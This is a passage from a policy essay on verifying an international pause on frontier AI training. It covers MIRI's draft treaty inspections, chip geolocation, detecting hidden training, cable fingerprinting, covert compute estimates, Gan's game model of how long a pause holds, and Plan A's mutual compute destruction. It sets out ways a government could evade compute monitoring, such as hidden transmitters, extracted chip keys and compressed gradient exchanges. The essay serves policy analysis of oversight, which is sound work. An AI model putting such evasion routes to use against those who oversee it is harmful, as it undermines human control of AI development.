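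The draft provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. Each country faces at most twenty such inspections a year, so the inspectors would need good intelligence about where to look. A more serious weakness is that the Executive Council must approve every inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own soil, although a veto would look suspicious.

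Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from several servers around the world, and the speed of light would limit how far it could be from each one. If a server received the reply within a millisecond, the chip would have to be within 150 kilometres of that server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a government trying to cheat covertly.

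Some obstacles are political. In August 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) drew attention to Beijing's suspicion that American chips contained secret means of access. A mechanism like the one in the MIRI draft, which would let foreigners locate a chip or switch it off, is hard to distinguish from such a back door. Chinese officials would probably want to help design it and to have the right to take samples apart.

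### Telling training from inference

A chip that is switched off can't train anything, and an inspector can confirm that it is off with a power meter. Shutdown is the draft's fallback whenever inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. The check is reliable and reveals almost nothing else to inspectors, but people lose the AI services the chips were running.

A less drastic method is to slow the connections between chips. When chips train a model together, they must exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange is a terabyte of data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. At 10 megabits a second, a group could send out text faster than it could generate it, but a single exchange of corrections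 would take over nine days, and a large training run needs many thousands of exchanges. These limits would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

A cheat could reduce the traffic by compressing the corrections or exchanging them less often. Each group could also train by itself. At 40 percent of their top speed, 128 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models in about 23 days. Slow connections would therefore stop large pretraining runs much more reliably than post-training, especially since a model that learns by trial and error spends much of its training time generating attempts, which is inference.

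To allow some training and forbid the rest, inspectors need a record of what every chip has been doing. The operator keeps a log, and the inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, then work out whether the unconfirmed hours would be enough for a violation. If inspectors confirmed 97 percent of a month's work at a site with 10,000 H100s, the remaining 3 percent would be 216,000 chip-hours, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP at 40 percent of top speed. That is too little to train a forbidden new model, but it is three times the limit for further training of an existing one. At a site ten times larger, the same 3 percent would be enough to exceed both limits.

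Inspectors can test the log by rerunning some of the computations it records and comparing the results. If 1 percent of the entries are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false entry. But to do this, inspectors need the operator's code and data, and a data centre that both sides trust to run them without leaking anything. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order".

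*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a way to postpone the disclosure. A device on every cable into and out of a data centre computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of all the data that passes through. The auditor receives the fingerprints, which don't reveal the contents, while the operator keeps the data. Later the auditor can request the original data from any period. That data goes to a secure facility, where software checks it against the rules. If the operator has altered the data, its fingerprints won't match the ones the auditor received.

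MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists what monitoring a data center's cables could prove, including that the site runs only approved models and has conducted no unreported training, even within a single server. This works only if the data passes through the monitored cables. An operator might send data by another route, such as a hidden transmitter or tiny variations in the power supply, and both projects are largely about closing off such routes.

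Another approach is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work the operator has declared. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Cost would not be a great obstacle. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, the first round of monitoring hardware for Plan A would cost less than ten billion dollars, and monitoring would later add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

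How soon governments can enforce a rule therefore depends on which rule they choose. Power meters, cameras and slow connections are enough to police a halt to all large training, so that halt could begin while engineers were still working on finer tools. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the most confident case for simple methods, comparing a secret training run to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison works for a big run at a declared site but works poorly for the waiting period Amodei proposes, because inspectors would have to distinguish a model helping to build its successor from the same model writing ordinary software on the same chips. Scher and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone could monitor inference that closely.

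### Asking the people who work there

A secret project needs researchers, electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. If fifty of those few hundred disappeared from public life, foreign intelligence services would probably notice. A handful of people exploring a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

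The draft would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government in the room. That person's presence would protect the researcher from misconduct by the foreign officials, but would make it dangerous to say anything useful. For people who come forward on their own, the draft promises anonymous channels, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and requires countries to offer them and their families asylum.

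Retaliating against a whistleblower would breach the agreement. But an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret military project would risk prosecution for espionage in either country, and the council could not condemn the prosecuting government without that government's consent. Asylum also helps only those who manage to leave the country. Whistleblowers are probably the best defence against a carefully hidden project, but the agreement could do least to protect them from a government determined to hide one.

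### What inspections give away

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used this kind of problem to explain why arms control is so rare. A state will accept limits only if it can see that its rival is obeying them. But inspections may also give that state information that would help it win a war, for example by showing where the rival's weapons are and how to destroy them. If reassuring one side takes more openness than the other can safely allow, they can't make a deal, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

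The first step in the MIRI draft, a complete register of data centres, raises this difficulty because the register would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues treat this as an advantage, since concentrated chips are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, but a general responsible for defending the data centres would see it as a vulnerability. Intelligence agencies and armed forces also run large clusters, and neither government will readily let the other's officials inspect them.

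Governments have abused inspections before. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons, and American intelligence used the operation to listen in on Iraqi military communications. Friedman thinks Plan A's verification, which is supposed to work without trust, still requires each side to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

There are three main ways to reduce the risk that inspectors steal secrets. One is to collect less. Inspectors can check a limit on connection speed without access to code, and the draft forbids them to carry data or storage devices out of a training facility. Another is to have machines examine the secrets and report only whether the site has followed the rules, as the fingerprinting design would. The third, in Plan A, is to publish nearly all of companies' research, which leaves inspectors with much less to steal.

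Each remedy has a weakness. Collecting less information gives weaker assurance. Automated checks protect secrets only if both sides trust the hardware and software that run them, which again raises the suspicion of back doors. Openness about commercial research doesn't show what happens at military sites. For those sites, the draft would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but physical inspections would be lightest where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

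The conflict between inspection and secrecy is probably milder for AI than for many weapons, because inspectors don't need to know what a model can do to confirm that nobody is training it. They mostly need to look at wires and meters. The conflict gets worse as the rules become more permissive, because officials would have to look at a training run's code and data before approving it.

### The chips that nobody finds

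Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. The underlying estimate is a range. Plan A's supplement on covert projects, quoted by a reader beneath *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both the diversion and the American search are competent. China could then hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If the remaining probability is split evenly, there is a one-in-ten chance that China could hide more. A longer preparation or a less competent search would raise the figure.

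Even a small share of the world's AI chips can be a large number. The AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, roughly half of them doing AI research. The table's figures are for chips running at 40 percent of top speed. The last column is also based on the simplification that research advances in proportion to compute.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the world's total | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to match one month of the world's open research |
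|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (covert project in the scenario) | 0.25% | 6 days | 17 years |
| 1.5 million (median estimate quoted by the reader) | 0.75% | 2 days | 5½ years |
| 3 million (the missing 1.5 percent) | 1.5% | 1 day | 2¾ years |

Even the smallest of these projects could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in under a week, so hidden chips would be enough to train a strong model. The case for Plan A is that a covert project would have far less compute for research than everyone else and would fall further behind each year. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage.

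The result depends heavily on how research progress is assumed to scale with compute. If progress rose only with the square root of compute, because large laboratories duplicate one another's work, the project with 500,000 chips would need 14 months to match one month of open research, rather than 17 years. A covert project could also copy everything that Plan A obliges companies to publish. A co-author says the plan would therefore improve AI mainly by adding chips and would restrict new algorithms, because a secret laboratory can copy an algorithm but not a data centre.

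The reader who quoted the supplement also worries about a sudden breakthrough. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 1.5 million H100s could run more than a million artificial brains if someone discovered how to build them. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that discoveries that bring large advances with far less compute than frontier projects use have been rare, and that nothing in Plan A would make them more common. This is reasonable for any given year but less reassuring over a decade, especially if the covert project has AI researchers.

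A covert project would also be hard to sustain. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the project would need a secret supply of replacements. If the chance of discovery were 10 percent a year, it would have about a one-in-three chance of going undetected for ten years. The co-author notes that the figure of 1.5 million chips does not account for later detection. The AI Futures Project also says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

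Epoch AI's smuggling estimate gives some reason to doubt that the hidden share would be so small. Its median of 660,000 chips would be 1.5 percent of a world total of 44 million, and the share would be higher at the end of 2025, when the world had far fewer chips than that. But smugglers hide the purchase from American officials, and the chips may still end up in a large Chinese data centre that inspectors could find. The estimate therefore casts more doubt on sales records than on the search as a whole.

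If the world had the same number of chips under either plan, hiding 1.5 percent of them would be more dangerous under MIRI's prohibition than under Plan A. Permitted AI capabilities keep advancing under Plan A, whereas a covert project could overtake everyone else during a long halt. Scher and colleagues therefore stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The best protection under their proposal would be to start early, while there were fewer chips to hide.

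### What happens after a breach

Suppose inspectors find 2,000 chips missing from the register. The discrepancy might be a clerical error or the start of a secret project. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a government with a concern notifies the other side, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The article is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. If the complaining government isn't satisfied with the explanation, it can go to the Executive Council, which may ask for more documents or send inspectors.

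Even this timetable is slow compared with how quickly a large site could break the limit. At the fairly optimistic speed that the draft's timetable assumes, a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. But it would need about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so there might still be time to stop a run on the scale of the largest in 2025.

If the council finds a breach, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Sanctions could hurt a small country that depends on imported chips. They would have less effect on the United States or China, which could retaliate, and neither country would vote to punish itself.

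Article XII covers what happens if all this fails. It sets conditions on the draft's protective actions, which range from cyberattacks to air strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a party with credible evidence of a dangerous project must first try measures such as trade restrictions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly explain what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may not seize territory or overthrow a government, and it must stop once the threat is gone. The other parties promise not to treat a measured attack as an act of aggression or to retaliate.

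One objection is that this invites escalation. The attacker decides whether its own evidence is credible, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. Governments get such judgements wrong, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. Under the draft, any unauthorized run above the limits is presumed dangerous, so even one with a harmless purpose could provide grounds for an attack. A government whose citizens had just died in an air strike would also give little weight to a promise not to retaliate that it had made in peacetime.

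Scher and colleagues answer that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says. They also hope the deadlines are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they attack. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case a much stronger state attacked one without nuclear weapons. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre could lead to nuclear war, so each government might doubt that the other would carry one out. Article XII would therefore deter smaller countries better than China and the United States, whose cheating would matter most.

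## How long could a pause hold?

Discovering a breach helps a country only if it still has time to respond. A pause on training doesn't stop factories from making chips, so a government that cheats in the second year has far more compute than one that cheats in the first month. This shortens the response window, the time one country has to act before the other's breach becomes decisive, even if the visible gap between their AI hasn't changed.

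### The chips that pile up

As soon as the pause ended, developers could use the extra chips to train a much larger model than any before it, and to run far more copies of any AI system that does AI research. Belrose warned of this hardware overhang in 2023. People still disagree about how big the resulting jump in capability would be.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a deal broke down after some years, developers might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without the delay. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year if it started in 2029 might take only a month if it started in 2033.

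The researcher Tom Davidson arrives at larger figures in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, using Plan A's own numbers. In that scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion in 2033 would therefore be 25 times faster than one in 2030, and a year of progress would take two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster, and the same progress would take less than a day.

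Much depends on that factor of five. If research speed rises only with the square root of compute, a tenfold increase makes research about three times faster, and the year of progress would take five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* also points out that some steps take a fixed time however many chips a developer has, such as waiting a week to see whether an attempt worked. If such waits made up a tenth of the year, the year of progress would take at least about five weeks with any amount of compute. That would still be alarmingly fast, but it would give a government more time to act than a single day would.

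Algorithms would also accumulate, because companies under Plan A would publish even the methods that governments then banned. A country that left the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. As the 2030s went on, more companies and countries would own enough chips to try this.

Davidson concedes that the overhang hardly matters to someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to end in extinction anyway. It matters most to someone who thinks a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, because then the chips built during the deal would create the danger.

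### A model of the shrinking window

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to work out when a pause would stop being worth keeping. Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, and assumes that compute doubles every six months whether or not either country pauses.

Gan measures capability, *F*, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's progress follows this equation:

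*speed of progress = φ(F) × √(x × K)*

Here *K* is the country's compute, *x* is the share it spends on making AI more capable, and *φ(F)* is how productive research is at capability *F*. Better models make research more productive, so *φ* rises tenfold as *F* goes from 0 to 1. Because of the square root, four times as much compute only doubles the speed of progress. At full speed, the leader spends half its compute on this research and takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, including 15 months to reach 0.5.

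The follower has two sources of progress:

*speed of progress = own research + 0.106 × gap*

The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, diffusion contributes less as the gap closes, and most of the follower's final progress has to come from its own slower research. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

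A simpler version with constant speeds gives about the same answer. The catch-up time is the lag multiplied by (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, where *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. A follower that gets four-fifths of its progress from diffusion has a *u* of 4, so with a six-month lag it would catch up in 6 × 5 × ln 5 / 4, or about 12 months. This is also roughly how long the leader could pause alone before the follower overtook it.

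When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating after a year has four times as much compute as at the start, and its research runs twice as fast at the same capability, so it needs only 8.61 months to catch up. If it starts cheating after two years, it needs 5.74 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

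### What each country would pay to keep the deal

To find out whether the countries would keep the pause, Gan gives each outcome a value. Surviving is worth 1 to each country. Full strategic control over the other is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one gets away with a secret advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

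| What happens | Calculation | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other never responds | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, but successful cheating is worth 3.2. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own program and the two countries end up in a race. Cheating and complying are equally attractive when cheating has a 68 percent chance of success (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5). Monitoring therefore deters cheating if it has at least a 32 percent chance of exposing it in time for the other side to respond.

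A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to give the same chance of exposing a cheat. If monitoring would expose a cheat at an average rate of *m* times a month and the window lasts *w* months, the chance of exposure is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this to reach 32 percent, *m* must be at least 0.383 / *w*. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the difference in payoff between a joint pause and a race. This leads to Gan's rule that cooperation is possible while the loss from the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance is no greater than either side's gain from cooperating. With these numbers, *m* can't exceed 0.0556, so the window must last at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

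| Month of the pause | Compute, compared with the start | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Within the limit of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 2× | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 4× | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 8× | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 16× | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than bear the burden of the inspections.

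In Gan's example, which assumes a planned pause of 36 months, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause remains that the follower couldn't catch up before the scheduled restart, so the game no longer applies. Doubling the cost raises the minimum window to 13.79 months, longer than the 12 available at the start, and the countries never make a deal. Slow decisions also shorten the period in which cooperation is possible, which ends at month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its program and at month 10.9 if it needs two.

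The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let each other verify it. Gan's simulation suggests that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that reduction to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent. A joint pause is then worth more, cheating is less tempting, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. This benefit would disappear if verifying the safety work raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

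### What the dates depend on

All these dates come from illustrative inputs and are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, and takes the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Changing one input at a time moves the date a good deal:

| Changed assumption | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
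|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Developing AI from 0 to 1 takes 36 months at full speed | 19.1 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in a race, rather than half | 10.8 |
| The leader's chance to cheat also improves as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, and gets nothing from diffusion | Never |

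The table's fifth row concerns the leader's own opportunity to cheat. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If growing compute also shortens this period, it becomes the shorter of the two, and cooperation ends sooner.

The result also depends on what counts as losing. Gan treats the leader as beaten once the follower passes the leader's frozen capability, and a temporary lead might be enough to win a war or disable a rival's data centres. But in the same simulation, when the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches the top first, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating, and its shrinking catch-up time no longer threatens the pause.

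Several simplifications make the agreement look easier than it would be. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that everyone believes their findings, and that the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that governments worry more about the secrets monitoring exposes. Few security officials would be content with a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat. At the starting cost, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives about a 49 percent chance even on the first day, so a government that insisted on better than even odds would never sign.

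Other assumptions make a pause look harder to hold. Gan assumes that each government makes one set of decisions at a review and can't renegotiate, whereas real governments would have future dealings to protect. Gan also assumes that monitoring never gets cheaper, though engineers would spend the pause improving it, and that compute grows at the same rate with or without a pause, though companies might order fewer chips if they couldn't train with them.

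The least intuitive result is that a more dangerous race can make a pause harder to enforce. The risks in the game are much milder than those in Gan's simulation, in which a race from the start leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time. With the simulated risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. If governments think AI is that dangerous, they need a response to cheating other than racing.

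### Plan A's five years

In the Plan A scenario, governments hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. That is 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Kokotajlo's group would also let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

But compute grows more slowly in those years of the scenario. According to a supplement quoted by Forethought, the stock of compute grows 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034, compared with fourfold in Gan's example. In Gan's example, the follower's window becomes too short once compute has grown about ninefold. At the middle of Plan A's range, that growth would take about four years and nine months, so the window would become too short only about three months before the five-year pause ended.

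Plan A would also make the rivals more alike, which would tend to shorten the time a pause could hold. China could read everyone's published algorithms, and by 2040 it would have 20 percent of the world's compute, compared with America's 35 percent. Gan's formula for two equal countries gives only about 31 months if a 12-month lead is decisive and compute grows at Plan A's middle rate. Both figures are rough, partly because Gan's example freezes AI at an earlier stage than Plan A does. Still, they suggest that negotiators should care at least as much about how fast compute grows during a pause as about its planned length.

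### Data centres that a rival can destroy

The AI Futures Project anticipated the overhang in Plan A. Parties to the deal would threaten to destroy each other's new data centres, an arrangement the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapsed, the world would return to roughly the amount of compute it had before.

Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours two ways to let the United States and China cut off each other's computing power, and he would use both. In the first, new chips would work only while they received a code from the rival country, so either government could shut down the other's chips by withholding the code. Politicians might suspect that someone could hack this system, so the second method is cruder. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. In a crisis, each could seize the other's, and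 the staff would presumably destroy the chips first to keep the enemy from getting them. Using third countries is meant to avoid missile strikes on places like Northern Virginia, which could start a world war.

If Canada or Mongolia refused, Kokotajlo would look for other hosts and offer them money, jobs or a share in the data centres. He admits that talks could fail to settle who gets the power to destroy what.

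### Davidson's objection, and the reply

Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study the fire. The plan depends entirely on the threat of destruction, and he sees three ways that threat could fail.

Other countries might detect the breach too late. If an intelligence explosion takes days, the cheating country could finish it, or copy out the model's weights and algorithms just before losing the data centres. Destroying the data centres might also take too long, because the cheating country could send troops to guard them or secretly disable the shut-off switches. The arrangement gets even harder with more than two leading powers. If the United States could reach only some European data centres and China could reach the rest, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the others.

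Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy a rival's data centres would decide not to. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here deter enforcement, because a country that punishes a breach can expect to lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

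China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing an American breach, because doing so would worsen its position in the race that followed. Some chips stay in storage beyond the rival's reach, divided between countries in the same proportions as before the deal. Davidson calculates that mutual destruction would cut China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth.

As a possible fix, Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval if the systems detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy. Governments would also have to trust AI systems with that decision, even though distrust of AI systems was their reason for pausing.

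Kokotajlo agrees that the costs are "definitely huge, but that's good". If they were small, he argues, a country might destroy data centres over a tariff. He wants governments to destroy them only to prevent something they fear even more, such as a rival gaining total power over them, and to settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. He expects total research transparency to help with slow detection, since rival companies and foreign governments could read a data centre's activity logs as they appeared.

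Kokotajlo also accepts that the threat could fail. In his example, a new American president favours AI, alignment research has made real progress, and US companies begin letting AI improve itself. Other countries are uneasy, but not enough to ruin their own economies, so they let it happen. He thinks this would still be far better than the present course, because the world would have had several slower years to study the risks, and the other governments would have judged the danger tolerable.

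That is a good answer when a government holds back because it thinks the risk is low, but it doesn't cover one that thinks the risk is high and spends several days arguing about whether to act. On Davidson's figures for 2040, that delay would be enough to lose the race.

### Capping chip production instead

In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time falls only because compute keeps growing, so a complete halt to chip production would stop it from falling.

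Davidson favours a version of this in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal collapsed, everyone could race again, but they would first need time to build the extra chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement makes a similar proposal and guesses that heavy limits on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years.

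Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable alternative" and says he would be very happy with it, but gives several reasons for building data centres anyway. A government can destroy a data centre but can't undo the invention of an algorithm. He suspects that alignment fails mostly when AI changes in kind, and that bigger versions of familiar models are only slightly riskier. Safer designs may also need more compute. Today's models often write out their reasoning in readable text, and future models might use a more efficient internal code that people can't read. If readable models needed ten times as much compute, a world with ten times as many chips could still run them.

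Davidson agrees that readable models are a large advantage, but thinks governments should begin with the cap because it is easier to reverse. They can always allow more data centres later, although these take a while to build. They would struggle to get rid of valuable ones that people had come to rely on. Kokotajlo's point about algorithms also concerns reversibility, since a government can destroy a data centre, though it may never be willing to, but nobody can take back an algorithm once a hidden laboratory has copied it. Davidson would reduce such copying with better security, methods that work only on very large clusters, and software that runs badly on chips it wasn't written for.

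The case for a cap on chips looks stronger for a pause of a year or two than for Plan A's whole decade. Most of the safety benefit Kokotajlo expects from extra chips comes from building larger models of a familiar kind, which a pause on frontier training would forbid anyway.

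## In what order should the measures come?

A pause, an inspection system and a treaty take different amounts of time to prepare, and each would be easier if the others already existed. By late 2026, people had proposed four sequences. The sequences differ mainly in whether developers should stop before governments can check on them properly, or only afterwards.

| Sequence | What must be true before the first step | What developers do meanwhile | Where it could stall | What remains if it does |
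|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools first | One government will pay for the work | Carry on | The tools exist, but nobody decides to use them | Monitoring equipment, trained staff, knowledge of where chips are |
| Gradual build-up | US and Chinese leaders will sign a declaration | Carry on until the fourth of six stages | Between sharing information and accepting limits | Hotlines, advance notice of large training runs |
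| Pause first | Both governments will halt training before they know the final terms | Stop, then resume under joint rules | When governments have to agree on those rules | A register of chips, and a halt that someone must extend or abandon |
| Agreed triggers | Both governments accept the same warning signs | Carry on until a sign appears | When a sign appears and one side disputes it | Shared tests and incident reports |

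### Build the tools and decide later

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want a way to slow AI development to be in place before anyone decides to use it. The commentator Zvi strongly endorses this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the US government was already intervening in the industry. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its abilities.

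The think tank IFP (Institute for Progress) names specific tools, which the signatories don't. It wants companies and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to form a consortium that would build prototypes, provide hardware for testing them, and construct one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to work on monitoring other countries' compute without those countries' cooperation. Scher and colleagues add other steps governments could take today, such as setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials and getting confidential briefings from AI labs. They also ask governments not to build covert data centres, which would make a later agreement harder.

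One willing government could start on this list without asking China for anything, and companies could start even sooner. In a comment on the statement, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

The most likely failure is that the tools work but nobody uses them. The signatories set no deadline, and they don't say who would decide to slow down or on what evidence. AI development also continues while the engineers build the tools. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring could become much harder with delay, as AI speeds up its own development, chips spread to more owners and the supply chain loses its bottlenecks. After two years of work, the engineers might have a good solution only to the problem as it stood when they started.

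AI Frontiers argues that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for equipment that protects secrets during inspections. The argument is right for a full stop on large training runs, but less convincing for more detailed rules.

The other three sequences need much the same tools, so developing them would be useful even if this sequence stalled. That is a strong reason to start immediately, but it doesn't justify delaying everything else until the tools are ready.

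### Six stages from a declaration to a halt

In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path from present conditions to a halt, which they say is not a recommendation. They don't say what would allow the parties to move from one stage to the next, so the last column below is inferred from what each stage involves.

| Stage | What happens | What would have to be in place first |
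|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | US and Chinese leaders renounce some uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and elections. Both start tracking chips and studying verification | Two leaders willing to sign |
| 2. Transparency | The two countries exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and data centres, without weights or algorithms. They announce very large training runs in advance | Secure channels, and governments that know what their own companies are doing |
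| 3. Commitments | They negotiate the training ban, chip controls and research restrictions, and test inspection methods on each other | Working prototypes, and agreement on which runs count as large |
| 4. Agreement | The treaty and the halt take effect | A signed text, tested inspections, and a good idea of where the chips are |
| 5. Preparation | The world works on alignment, misuse, economic disruption and concentration of power | A halt that holds |
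| 6. Superintelligence | The world puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence safely | The solutions |

The first stage requires little of either country. It extends a 2024 US-Chinese understanding that limits AI's control over nuclear weapons, and no company would have to change its plans. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed something similar for the two governments' September dialogue on AI, suggesting that they find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

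Putting the halt fourth is a problem. Scher and colleagues give no dates, but if each of the first three stages took a year, the halt would begin around the end of 2029. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² by then to rule out the same models as it would today. Someone might also have built a model that could automate much of AI research, in which case it would no longer be safe to keep using existing models, as the draft allows.

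Governments could shorten the later stages by preparing during the earlier ones. Scher and colleagues propose that, before the treaty takes effect, each country start monitoring domestic clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, preparing buildings for relocated chips and training staff. Companies that expected the treaty could install cameras and slow their data connections themselves, so inspectors would only need to check the work.

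A plan that begins with two countries would also have to bring in others fairly quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years.

If the process stopped after the second stage, Washington and Beijing would be less likely to mistake a routine training run for a threat, but each would have told the other where its data centres were without getting any limits in return. Stopping just before the fourth stage would be more awkward. Until then, a government can leave whenever it likes. Once the treaty is in force, a country that leaves must give a year's notice, send its large chip clusters abroad or disable them, and accept that others may still attack a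 dangerous project on its soil. A hesitant government would therefore have a strong reason to keep negotiating and never sign.

### Stop first and negotiate afterwards

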